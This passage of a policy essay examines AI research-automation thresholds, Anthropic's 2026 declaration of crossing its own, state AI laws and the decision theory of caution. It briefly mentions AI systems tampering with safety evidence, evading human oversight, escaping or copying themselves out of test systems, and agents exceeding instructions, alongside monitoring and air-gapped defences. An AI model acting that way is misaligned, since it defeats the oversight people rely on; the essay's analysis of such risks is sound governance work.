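| OpenAI, "High" | Like "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | None | Strengthen security |
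| OpenAI, "Critical" | "A superhuman research-scientist agent" | A new generation "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", for several months | Halt further development until it has defined adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | AI could "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI, at similar cost | AI progress "substantially accelerating" because of AI, for example to double its earlier rate | Strengthen security, and review safety before large-scale use, including inside the company |

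Doubling the pace of progress would cross Anthropic's threshold and probably Google DeepMind's, but OpenAI's Critical threshold needs a fivefold speed-up. It is also the only one of these thresholds that requires a halt. If OpenAI relied on the speed test alone, it would need several months to confirm the speed-up, and three months at five times the 2024 pace would bring 15 months' worth of progress. A superhuman research agent would count as Critical without that wait.

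Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as fitting two normal years of progress into one. If a company triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its algorithms in a normal year, the combined gain is worth a ninefold increase in computing power. Because gains multiply, a year at double the rate would be worth an 81-fold increase, not an 18-fold one. Anthropic compares its progress with the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, so that a recovery after a slow year doesn't count as an acceleration.

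The company only has to find it "plausible" that AI research automation accounts for much of the doubling. That standard is sensible, given how much trouble METR had separating AI's contribution from other causes. The word "expect" matters even more, because it lets the company act on a forecast instead of waiting for figures on finished models, which reflect research done months earlier.

The weak part is the response. On reaching the threshold, Anthropic plans to:

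- pay for ambitious research on security;
- log all critical AI development, and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or by AI systems;
- test systematically whether its models are aligned, meaning that they act as the company intends;
- get better at finding jailbreaks, the tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards;
- publish its progress, with at least one outside review.

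None of these measures limits how fast research may go. Anthropic recommends more for the industry as a whole. It says developers should show, for instance, that not even their own chief executive could use the models to help cause a catastrophe, and that the models have not acquired dangerous goals. It also says they should account for possible tampering with the evidence by AI systems, since by then AI might be doing much of the safety analysis. But Anthropic does not promise to follow these recommendations unilaterally.

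### Anthropic's threshold in 2026

Anthropic's policy used to include a firmer response. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company had pledged to stop training AI that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. It dropped the pledge in February 2026. Anthropic explains in the new policy that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider's personal defence of the change, adds that the old commitments were never as firm as people thought, because Anthropic had always been able to revise them and had warned that it might if its rivals made no similar promises.

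In a risk report published the same month, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the usual tests had become too easy to be informative, so this conclusion depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out.

In its May review, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Besides the problems with the survey, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed in the end because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a whole field.

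METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI might speed up research substantially before automating all of it. This is the most important criticism for the Pandora's box argument, because a loop can become self-amplifying while people are still taking part, and a company that watches only for full automation could miss the turning point.

Anthropic revised its threshold for AI research automation before publishing its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. In the public version, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its progress, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true factor was above two. METR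 calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. In November, it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty. According to Mowshowitz, METR's overall estimate in November was about 2, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3, so nobody could be sure which side of the line the company was on. The public wording hid how close it was to that line.

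The next steps came quickly. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces them through the documents Anthropic filed to go public.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had occurred |
| 2 November | It added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
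| 5 November | METR published its assessment, and judged it plausible that models from mid-July had crossed the line |
| 6 November | Cotra read METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it |
| 9 November | Anthropic wrote that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold |

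Anthropic based the final decision on its overall pace and its forecasts for future models, not on results from the models it already had. Zinner notes that this is compatible with the previous day's statement, which concerned a single model. But the company did not tell investors which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. Its forecasts for future models are also among the evidence that METR could not publish, so outsiders do not know the reasons for the decision.

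### What changed afterwards

Anthropic at first said only that it was still "evaluating the implications", and Zinner found no separate announcement on its website. The visible changes came on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In September, he had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up.

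Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models.

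Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future AI more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this absurdly little. If superintelligence were six generations of Claude away, the waiting periods would add only 12 weeks in total. Häggström had earlier compared the race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Amodei's September proposal seemed to mean slowing to 50, though Häggström thought the driver ought to stop. After the second essay, Häggström put the new speed at 85.

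A fixed wait has the advantage of slowing a fast loop more than a slow one. If each generation takes three months, an extra 14 days lengthens it by about 15 per cent. If AI cut that time to two weeks, the same wait would double it. The wait also sets a minimum generation time, which by Ord's reasoning prevents growth from becoming infinite at a finite date. But a minimum of 14 days still allows up to 26 generations a year, and Anthropic can continue its research with older models during the wait.

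None of these three measures is among the responses listed in Anthropic's policy. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company had already completed one listed response, the improved search for jailbreaks, on 6 October, about a month before it declared the threshold met. The policy did not change, and the July version was still current on Anthropic's website on 2 December.

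### Whether the line worked

Someone who thinks the rule worked can point out that Anthropic declared the threshold met before its observed results had settled the question, which was the purpose of the word "expect". It made the declaration while preparing to sell shares, in a document for investors, where a false statement can have legal consequences. Outside reviewers had seen private data and published their disagreements. Within three weeks the company had announced steps that slowed it down in a close race. Without a written threshold, METR would have had nothing to measure the company against, and Anthropic would have had less reason to say anything.

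Anthropic may have noticed late. METR thought the company might have crossed the line by 15 July, 118 days before the announcement. At double the old pace, those days would have brought nearly eight months' worth of progress. Anthropic had also admitted that it recognised an earlier acceleration only afterwards. But most of the METR and Anthropic researchers who worked on the question leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed the line in July. METR also agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, so even if the declaration was late, the delay probably did little harm this time.

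On the third reading, the line doesn't bind anyone, because Anthropic wrote the rule, revised it during the year, took the measurements, decided what the public could see, and chose its own response. The November measures were voluntary, and Anthropic can end them at any time. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz predicts that companies will change a threshold if crossing it seems harmless.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, sees this as a conflict of interest that good intentions can't remove. Amodei may be sincerely worried, but his company is winning the race he wants to slow. In a companion newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale of shares. Amodei compares METR's monitoring to the supervision of banks, but banks listen to their supervisors because the government can punish them. METR can only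 publish its opinion, with whatever redactions the company asks for.

The record supports the third reading most strongly, at least for the required response and its enforcement. The other parts of the rule worked better. Anthropic had an indicator and a level, and the test, though slow and imprecise, led it to admit publicly that its research was speeding up. That admission is useful as a warning, but only if somebody can act on it.

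### What the law requires

Three American states have passed laws on the most advanced AI. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describe the main duties.

| Law | In force from | What large developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
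| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

SB 53 covers AI that a company uses only internally. A large developer's framework must address the risk of catastrophe from such use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. The developer must also regularly send California's emergency services office a summary of its assessments of that risk. The summaries are not public, and the developer does not have to report how much of its research is done by AI or how fast its models are improving. Chan and colleagues conclude that existing reporting rules either inadequately cover the internal use of AI in research or don't specify which indicators companies must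 report.

California can also fine a developer that breaks its own published framework. This gives voluntary promises some legal force, but also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic says in its policy that it covers legal duties beyond the policy in separate documents. The Illinois audits may have a similar weakness. If auditors mainly check whether a company followed its own framework, they can't enforce limits the framework doesn't contain.

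SB 53 also shows how quickly a line can become outdated. It defines a "frontier model" as one that takes more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, including later rounds of training. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the best, fall below that number. Legislators chose computing power because it is easy to count in advance, but it is now a less reliable guide to what a model can do. A large company that has trained a model above the line still has general duties under the law, but the duties for individual frontier models may not cover its best ones.

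### What governments could do

The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues was signed by people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as well as academic critics of the industry such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The signatories set out three priorities for governments. They want the preparations ready to use as the evidence comes in, because an intelligence explosion would move faster than ordinary policymaking.

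Their first priority is to find out what is happening inside the companies. Governments could require standard reports on how much research AI does, how fast algorithms are improving, and how a company decides to give AI systems more freedom. They could also have outsiders evaluate systems before a company starts using them internally, or place auditors permanently inside the company, as the American nuclear regulator does with inspectors at power stations. The strictest rules would apply only to companies whose AI is at or near the frontier in research ability. (Mowshowitz supports a quicker method, the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the evidence METR had to leave out.)

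The second priority is to be able to steer and slow an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could allow further development only with adequate monitoring, or limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period. Data-centre operators could prepare ways to pause particular research jobs without shutting down the rest. Some tests could run on computers disconnected from outside networks, so that AI systems could not escape or send out copies of themselves. Countries could also share incident reports, negotiate agreements, and rehearse crises in war games.

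The third priority is to prepare for what an intelligence explosion would do to society. Governments would need emergency plans for mass unemployment, international crises and loss of control. They would also need legal safeguards against officials who might use AI to escape the normal checks on their power. Such safeguards can take years to establish. Chan and colleagues warn that preparations are inadequate given the stakes, and that "the window for action may close" once an intelligence explosion begins.

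Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, one of the signatories, also called for caution that month in the essay *An Alien Mind*. It matters that he and Anthropic's Jack Clark put their names to proposals for constraining automated research, because their own companies are automating it.

Anthropic wants a way to pause that developers can verify in one another. Its policy already contains commitments that take effect only when the company can be confident that its rivals are doing the same, and without verification it could rarely have that confidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the five elements that Amodei wants in any federal law:

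1. Companies must assess the risks of their models.
2. They must have the models tested and audited.
3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies, with access like an employee's.
4. A speed limit prevents "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without people.
5. Companies must pace the frontier, which means slowing the growth of capabilities enough for safety work to keep up.

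Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed the AI rules. These proposals would supply the enforcement that Anthropic's own policy lacks. The speed limit would have to define "full" self-improvement precisely enough for an inspector to recognise it.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The main objection, as in Reason's headline, is that a line meant for future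 machines would already cover existing ones. A supporter might answer that this is deliberate, because a line drawn at superintelligence itself would come too late.

Casar said in November that a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, was a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban comes closer to the danger in the Pandora's box argument, but it is harder to define. Banning every use of AI to help build better AI would forbid what the leading companies do every day. If the ban covered only AI that works without people, a company could comply by having one person approve decisions without really checking them.

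Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, used an image close to Price's on 30 November, when he warned that AI might be near a tipping point after which it would improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office published the speech as *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026). Burnham wants countries to agree to a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. So far the proposal states a principle but sets no indicator or level. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) reports that Burnham puts international principles ahead of a British AI law. Countries may agree to such principles more easily than to a number, but they could then disagree about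 whether anyone had broken them.

### Verification, competition and abuse

A pause on automated research is difficult to verify because the same chips can be used to serve customers, run experiments, or run AI systems that do research. An inspector in a data centre can count the chips but can't see what they are doing, so inspectors would need access to records that companies guard closely from their rivals. Hiding a forbidden project would also become easier over time, because better software needs fewer chips to do the same work. Inspectors with access like an employee's would help with companies that cooperate, but they would be no use against an undisclosed project.

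Without such checks, competition limits how long anyone will wait. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would therefore use up about an eighth to a quarter of a lead that size. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

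*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same short lead. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The United States can't get those years from a lead of a few months, so it needs an agreement with China. Lifland would pause research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, Lifland would restart development, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

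The disagreement is mainly about how hard the safety problem is. If researchers need another year or two, a slowdown among American companies might give them much of that time, and a deal with China would be less urgent. If they need a decade, only an international agreement could give them enough time, however hard it is to verify.

A power to halt research could also be abused. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use a badly designed mechanism to slow down every company except one it favoured. Because a self-amplifying loop makes a small lead more valuable, even a few months of selective enforcement could give that company a large advantage. Officials might also ignore a real danger at a favoured company, or raise a false alarm about a rival.

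Rules that fix the indicator and the level in advance leave officials less room for favouritism, because a company can show in court that it is below the line. But the 10^26 threshold in SB 53 shows how badly outdated a fixed number can become. Legislators could let an independent regulator update the number on a set schedule, for all companies at once and with published reasons. That would make favouritism harder, though the updates would have to be frequent enough for a field in which the best models change every few months.

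## How much caution the argument justifies

The last step of the Pandora's box argument goes from "this might happen" to "this deserves serious attention now". Whether that step is justified depends on how likely the outcome is, how bad it would be, how much time and money that attention would take, and how much of the danger it could remove.

### "Big bang, low bar"

In 2023 Price condensed his view into the slogan "big bang, low bar", meaning that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He wants the phrase to warn against a mistake that even well-qualified people make, as "correlation is not causation" does in statistics.

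One way to make the rule exact is to multiply the size of a harm by its probability, which gives the expected loss. A 1 in 1,000 chance of 8,000 deaths has the same expected loss as eight certain deaths. A planner who cared only about expected loss would pay the same amount to prevent either.

Price also draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who argues that people facing real uncertainty, including scientists, should consider the consequences of being wrong. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), an early version of Price's paper, gives two of her examples. Emergency rooms run heart tests on many people with mild chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because sending home someone with a serious heart problem could be fatal. Criminal courts accept the opposite error, acquitting some guilty people so that they convict fewer innocent ones. Doctors and judges may be equally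 unsure of the facts, but their mistakes have different consequences.

In both versions of the paper, Price criticises Nature's June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, which called such warnings "fearmongering". The editors complain that doomsday talk, besides benefiting technology firms, encourages countries to race for powerful AI and lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Price replies that anyone who wants to dismiss the danger needs to be far more certain than someone who wants to investigate it, because wrongly dismissing a catastrophe would do so much harm. He also sees no need to choose between present and future risks, since governments have to deal with both.

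The editors' complaints don't make a catastrophe less likely, but they matter in deciding what to do. By Douglas's standard, people who raise an alarm should also consider the consequences of being wrong, and a faster arms race would be a serious one.

Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the whole species. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, that rate is roughly one in 10 million flights.

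The comparison with air travel works better as a reason to study AI than as a condition for allowing it. Airlines know their accident rate because they have made so many flights, and nobody can test a new kind of AI that way. Requiring proof that the risk was below 1 in 10 million would therefore amount to a ban. It is also unclear what in AI corresponds to a single flight. If it is the release of a model, and companies released 100 advanced models a year, each exactly at the limit, the yearly risk would be 1 in 100,000.

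### Attention and prohibition

People can take a risk from AI seriously without halting the work, just as police can inspect a suspicious package without closing the railway station for good. On average, a response is worth its cost when:

probability × harm × share of the danger removed > cost

Suppose the probability of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, and the harm would be 10 million times the cost of a research programme. If the programme removed 1 per cent of the danger, it would be worth ten times its cost. A ban that removed half the danger but cost 10,000 times as much as the programme would be worth only a twentieth of its cost. Someone could therefore consistently support the research and oppose the ban.

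Some responses fall between the two. Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, discuss experiments on H5N1 bird flu, which could help people prepare for a pandemic but could also start one. They suggest pricing the estimated risk and adding it to the cost of the research. A central body could estimate the risk, or the law could require laboratories to buy liability insurance and let insurers price the risk. Valuable work could then continue, and researchers would have a reason to look for safer methods.

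Insurance works for accidents that an insurer could afford to cover. No company could cover the loss of civilisation, and there might be nobody left to make a claim, so a public body would have to set the price for the worst outcomes.

### Acting on alarms that are usually false

Suppose 1 per cent of new developments in AI are dangerous, and researchers have a test that sounds an alarm for 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 developments, 10 would be dangerous and 990 harmless. The alarm would sound for 9 of the dangerous ones and 99 of the harmless ones, so eleven out of twelve alarms would be false.

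It can still make sense to act on every alarm. Responding to twelve alarms prevents one disaster on average, so it is worthwhile if a disaster would do more than twelve times as much harm as a single response. If responses worked only half the time, the disaster would have to do more than 24 times as much harm.

| What people know | Chance that the danger is real | Acting pays if the harm exceeds its cost by a factor of |
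|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 per cent | 100 |
| The test gave no alarm | 0.11 per cent | 892 |
| The test gave an alarm | 8.3 per cent | 12 |
| Two independent tests gave alarms | 45 per cent | 2.2 |

Judging by the table, the response should match the strength of the evidence. People can start with something that takes little effort after the first alarm, such as a closer inspection, and save more demanding measures for a second alarm. But the two tests must be independent, so a company shouldn't run both with copies of the same AI model.

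Even if a test gives no alarm, a response would still be justified if the possible harm were thousands of times larger than the harm done by acting. The example also depends on knowing how reliable the test is. People could estimate its false alarm rate using AI systems that turned out to be harmless, but they have no set of past AI catastrophes to measure how many it would detect.

### What waiting is worth

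A second example concerns when to open the box. Suppose opening it brings a gain of 100 with probability 0.9 and a loss of 500 with probability 0.1. The average is 90 − 50, or +40, so opening looks like a good bet. Now suppose people can find out what is inside by waiting, and that waiting loses them 5. They will then open the box only if the contents are good, and their average result is 90 − 5, or 85. If waiting reveals nothing, they make the same bet later, for an average of 40 − 5, or 35.

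| Choice | Average result |
|---|---|
| Never open the box | 0 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 35 |
| Open it now | 40 |
| Wait for a test that flags 90 per cent of bad boxes and 10 per cent of good ones | 71 |
| Wait and learn exactly what is inside | 85 |
| Open it now, if people could shut a bad box again for a total loss of only 20 | 88 |

Economists worked out the general principle in the 1970s while studying the environment. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a motorway around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind taking risks. In the box example, such planners would see +40 and open the box immediately.

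Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, reached a similar result. The value of being able to learn before making an irreversible choice is now called "quasi-option value". Here it is 50, the difference between 85 and 35. Business economists often use another measure, the whole advantage of waiting over acting now, after subtracting the loss from the delay. Here that is 45. Traeger (2013) compares the two measures in *What's the Option?*.

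The principle depends on learning. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that delay gains nothing if the uncertainty can't be resolved. A pause in AI development would therefore be worth much more if researchers used it for experiments that could change the decision and companies were willing to act on the results.

The right amount of caution also depends on whether the decision can be reversed. In the last row of the table, people do best by opening the box at once, because they can learn what is inside and still shut it easily. Someone who thinks companies could withdraw a dangerous AI system has good reason to favour trying things and correcting mistakes, while someone who expects a loss of control should value waiting more.

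Waiting can lose some of its value if a rival might open the box in the meantime without checking it. If everyone shares the gains and losses, waiting is still better than opening now unless the rival is more than 90 per cent likely to do so. If the rival keeps the gains but everyone suffers the losses, waiting is better only when that likelihood is below about 32 per cent. This is one reason companies find it much harder to pause alone than together.

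AI companies also choose how much to build, and the economist Larry Epstein found in 1980 that the principle can fail when investors can choose any amount. For instance, a firm expecting better information might buy more machinery now so that it could expand quickly if the news was good. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that the real exceptions are special cases and probably unimportant in practice.

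### Tiny probabilities of enormous harms

If a larger harm always lowers the bar, "big bang, low bar" might justify almost anything. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In Bostrom's 2009 version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the reward until even a tiny chance of getting it seems worth more than the wallet. Anyone who decides only by multiplying values by probabilities can be exploited in the same way, because the mugger can always promise more.

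Price accepts that this objection is reasonable, and imagines an impatient manager asking whether the safety team ever wants to launch. He replies that, in practice, people should consider the expertise of those raising the concern, and that the objection doesn't apply to AI at present because the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny".

The first reply helps distinguish AI researchers from muggers, but it doesn't settle what to do when researchers disagree, and Price acknowledges that major figures are on both sides. A stronger reply is that unsupported possibilities can be raised against any choice. Halting AI might also lead to extinction, for instance by depriving people of a defence against some future plague. Without evidence, nobody can tell which remote possibility is more likely, so neither is a good reason to act.

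Some evidence supports the Pandora's box argument, including measured acceleration in AI research and incidents in which AI agents exceeded their instructions. This evidence doesn't establish that a catastrophe will happen, but it makes the danger more credible than an arbitrary story with enormous stakes.

### The victims of caution

Caution can also cause deaths. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle, which forbids anything that might be harmful until someone proves it safe, defeats itself. Delaying a medicine protects patients from its side effects, but people it would have saved may die. The principle would therefore forbid both approving the medicine and delaying it.

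After the Fukushima accident in 2011, for example, Japan shut down its nuclear power stations, and electricity prices rose. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that people then used less heating, and that the extra deaths in cold weather outnumbered those from the accident.

Sunstein still supports a narrower precautionary rule for catastrophes, under which regulators pay special attention to the worst outcomes but also count the costs and dangers of preventing them. This is close to Price's position, as long as "big bang, low bar" also applies to the risks of delay.

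In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues against delay on the grounds that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition than like Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing, and superintelligence might cure both.

Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. If superintelligence worked, they would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for the rest of their lives, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately with a risk x of killing everyone would therefore raise average life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33 per cent.

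This compares launching now with never launching, but people could also wait for safety research to reduce the risk. The following table uses Bostrom's formula for the wait that gives the longest average life.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1 per cent a year | 10 per cent a year | 50 per cent a year | 90 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | No wait | No wait | 7 months | 8 months |
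| 20 per cent | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50 per cent | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting is worthwhile roughly as long as another year's delay reduces the risk from AI by more than the risk people would face from everything else that year. If safety research is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, a short wait brings most of the benefit.

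The formula probably overstates how many people would die during a short wait. If people have an average of 40 years left and the death rate is constant, 2.5 per cent of them die each year, or about 200 million. The actual figure, at 170,000 deaths a day, is about 62 million a year, or 0.8 per cent, because most people alive are young and the risk of dying rises with age. With realistic death rates, the best wait for a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year would be most of a decade instead of eight months.

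The bigger limitation is that Bostrom counts only people already alive. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that this leaves out future generations, and that most people would never accept a large chance of everyone's death in exchange for a very long life. He thinks AI companies should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a risk, and complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. In a discussion of the forum version, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the existing-people view all things considered, but thought it could be one part of a more plausible view.

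Bostrom's practical advice is less extreme than one might expect from the 97 per cent figure. He would move quickly towards AGI, then be ready to pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers would learn most from studying the actual system. He also prefers to respond to test results rather than fix a launch date in advance, which fits the box example. An early pause might drive development underground or into the military, or let advances in chips and algorithms build up and cause a sudden jump when the pause ended.

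This advice depends on people recognising the right time to stop. If AI research began speeding itself up without an obvious sign, they might reach the dangerous stage before they paused. People who expect clear evidence and a reliable way to stop can favour a late pause. Those who doubt either have a reason to slow down earlier, even though they would learn less from each month of delay.

### Failed forecasts

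Warnings about AI also have a long record of being premature. In November 1970, *Life* magazine published an article by Darrach about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (the title misspells the robot's name) quotes Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years". In the quoted prediction, the machine would reach genius level a few months later, and a few months after that its powers would be "incalculable". Darrach wrote that other researchers thought this too optimistic, and that many said it would take 15 years.

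The article contains most of the Pandora's box argument. Darrach describes work at Stanford on a computer that would write its own programs, and reports that researchers at MIT expected such machines to lead to computers that could design better computers, and so on indefinitely. He quotes Minsky as fearing that "the spiral could get out of control", and that people might never regain it.

Minsky denied making the famous prediction. According to histories of the field cited by Muehlhauser (2016), he protested when Darrach's article appeared and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, a leader of the Shakey project, said that Darrach had described demonstrations he never saw. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that Shakey could explore the moon for months without help, when it could barely get down a straight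 corridor.

The denial is therefore credible, although Minsky's later memory of his views doesn't prove what he told Darrach. Even if the denial is accurate, he was not a cautious forecaster. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

Not everyone shared his optimism. Muehlhauser cites a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in which only 27 per cent expected adult human-level machines within 20 years, and 42 per cent expected them to take more than 50. He concludes that early enthusiasm was real, but that later writers have often exaggerated it.

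Like Good's wrong dates, these failures are mainly evidence against confident timetables, though they are also some reason to think any particular warning is less likely to be right. Price gave no date in 2012, so his warning hasn't failed the way the *Life* prediction did.

The harm a false alarm does depends on how people respond to it. If governments had banned AI research in 1970 because they expected genius machines by 1978, they would have lost decades of useful technology. Paying a few researchers to study how to control such machines would have cost very little, and the work might have been useful later.

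### When people stop listening

Even a false alarm that does little direct harm can make people less willing to respond to the next one. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which were false at the time. In 2009 they reported that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. Bostrom mentions a similar danger for AI, that people who call for a pause may be discredited if nobody listens and no catastrophe follows.

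This changes the first worked example, which has eleven false alarms for every real one. If each false alarm made 5 per cent of the remaining listeners stop paying attention, only 57 per cent would be left after the eleventh. Any estimate of the harm done by acting on an alarm therefore has to include some loss of trust.

But keeping quiet about an 8 per cent danger would also damage trust if the danger turned out to be real. It is better to give the probability along with the warning. Someone who says there is a 1 in 12 chance of disaster hasn't made a mistake if nothing happens, although about 1 in 12 such warnings should come true over a long series. Modest responses help too, because people are more likely to forgive an unnecessary inspection than an unnecessary ban.

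### How small the probabilities really are

Published estimates of the danger from AI vary widely, but few are tiny. In the survey that Price cites, which Rob Bensinger ran in 2021, people who worked on long-term AI risk gave median estimates of 20 or 30 per cent for an existential catastrophe, depending on the question. People who choose that work are likely to be unusually worried. In a much larger 2023 survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, the median answer was a 5 per cent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

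The lowest well-known estimate comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, gave a median chance of 0.38 per cent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while specialists in AI risk gave 3 per cent. The superforecasters may have underestimated how fast AI would improve, since they gave it only about a 2 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did win one.

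These figures are opinions, and they cover every way AI might cause a catastrophe, not just self-programming. The danger from the sequence in the Pandora's box argument must be smaller than the total. But even using the superforecasters' estimate, it would have to be about 38,000 times smaller than the total to fall to Price's aviation benchmark.

An extremely low estimate is also hard to justify by argument alone. Suppose a critic is 95 per cent sure that AI research can't run away, and sees a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe if that is wrong. The overall risk is then at least 0.1 per cent, which is 10,000 times the benchmark of 1 in 10 million. To get down to the benchmark, the critic would have to be almost certain of every important step. The case for studying the danger therefore doesn't depend on tiny probabilities, so Pascal's mugging is not a good objection to it.

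The case for expensive measures depends more on the numbers. The following table converts each estimate into expected deaths among the 8 billion people now alive, treating the 5 per cent as if it were the probability of extinction. The last column shows how long it takes for the same number of people to die from all causes.

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Equivalent time at 170,000 deaths a day |
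|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million (aviation benchmark) | 800 | 7 minutes |
| 0.38 per cent (superforecasters) | 30 million | 6 months |
| 3 per cent (specialists in the tournament) | 240 million | 4 years |
| 5 per cent (AI researchers) | 400 million | 6.5 years |

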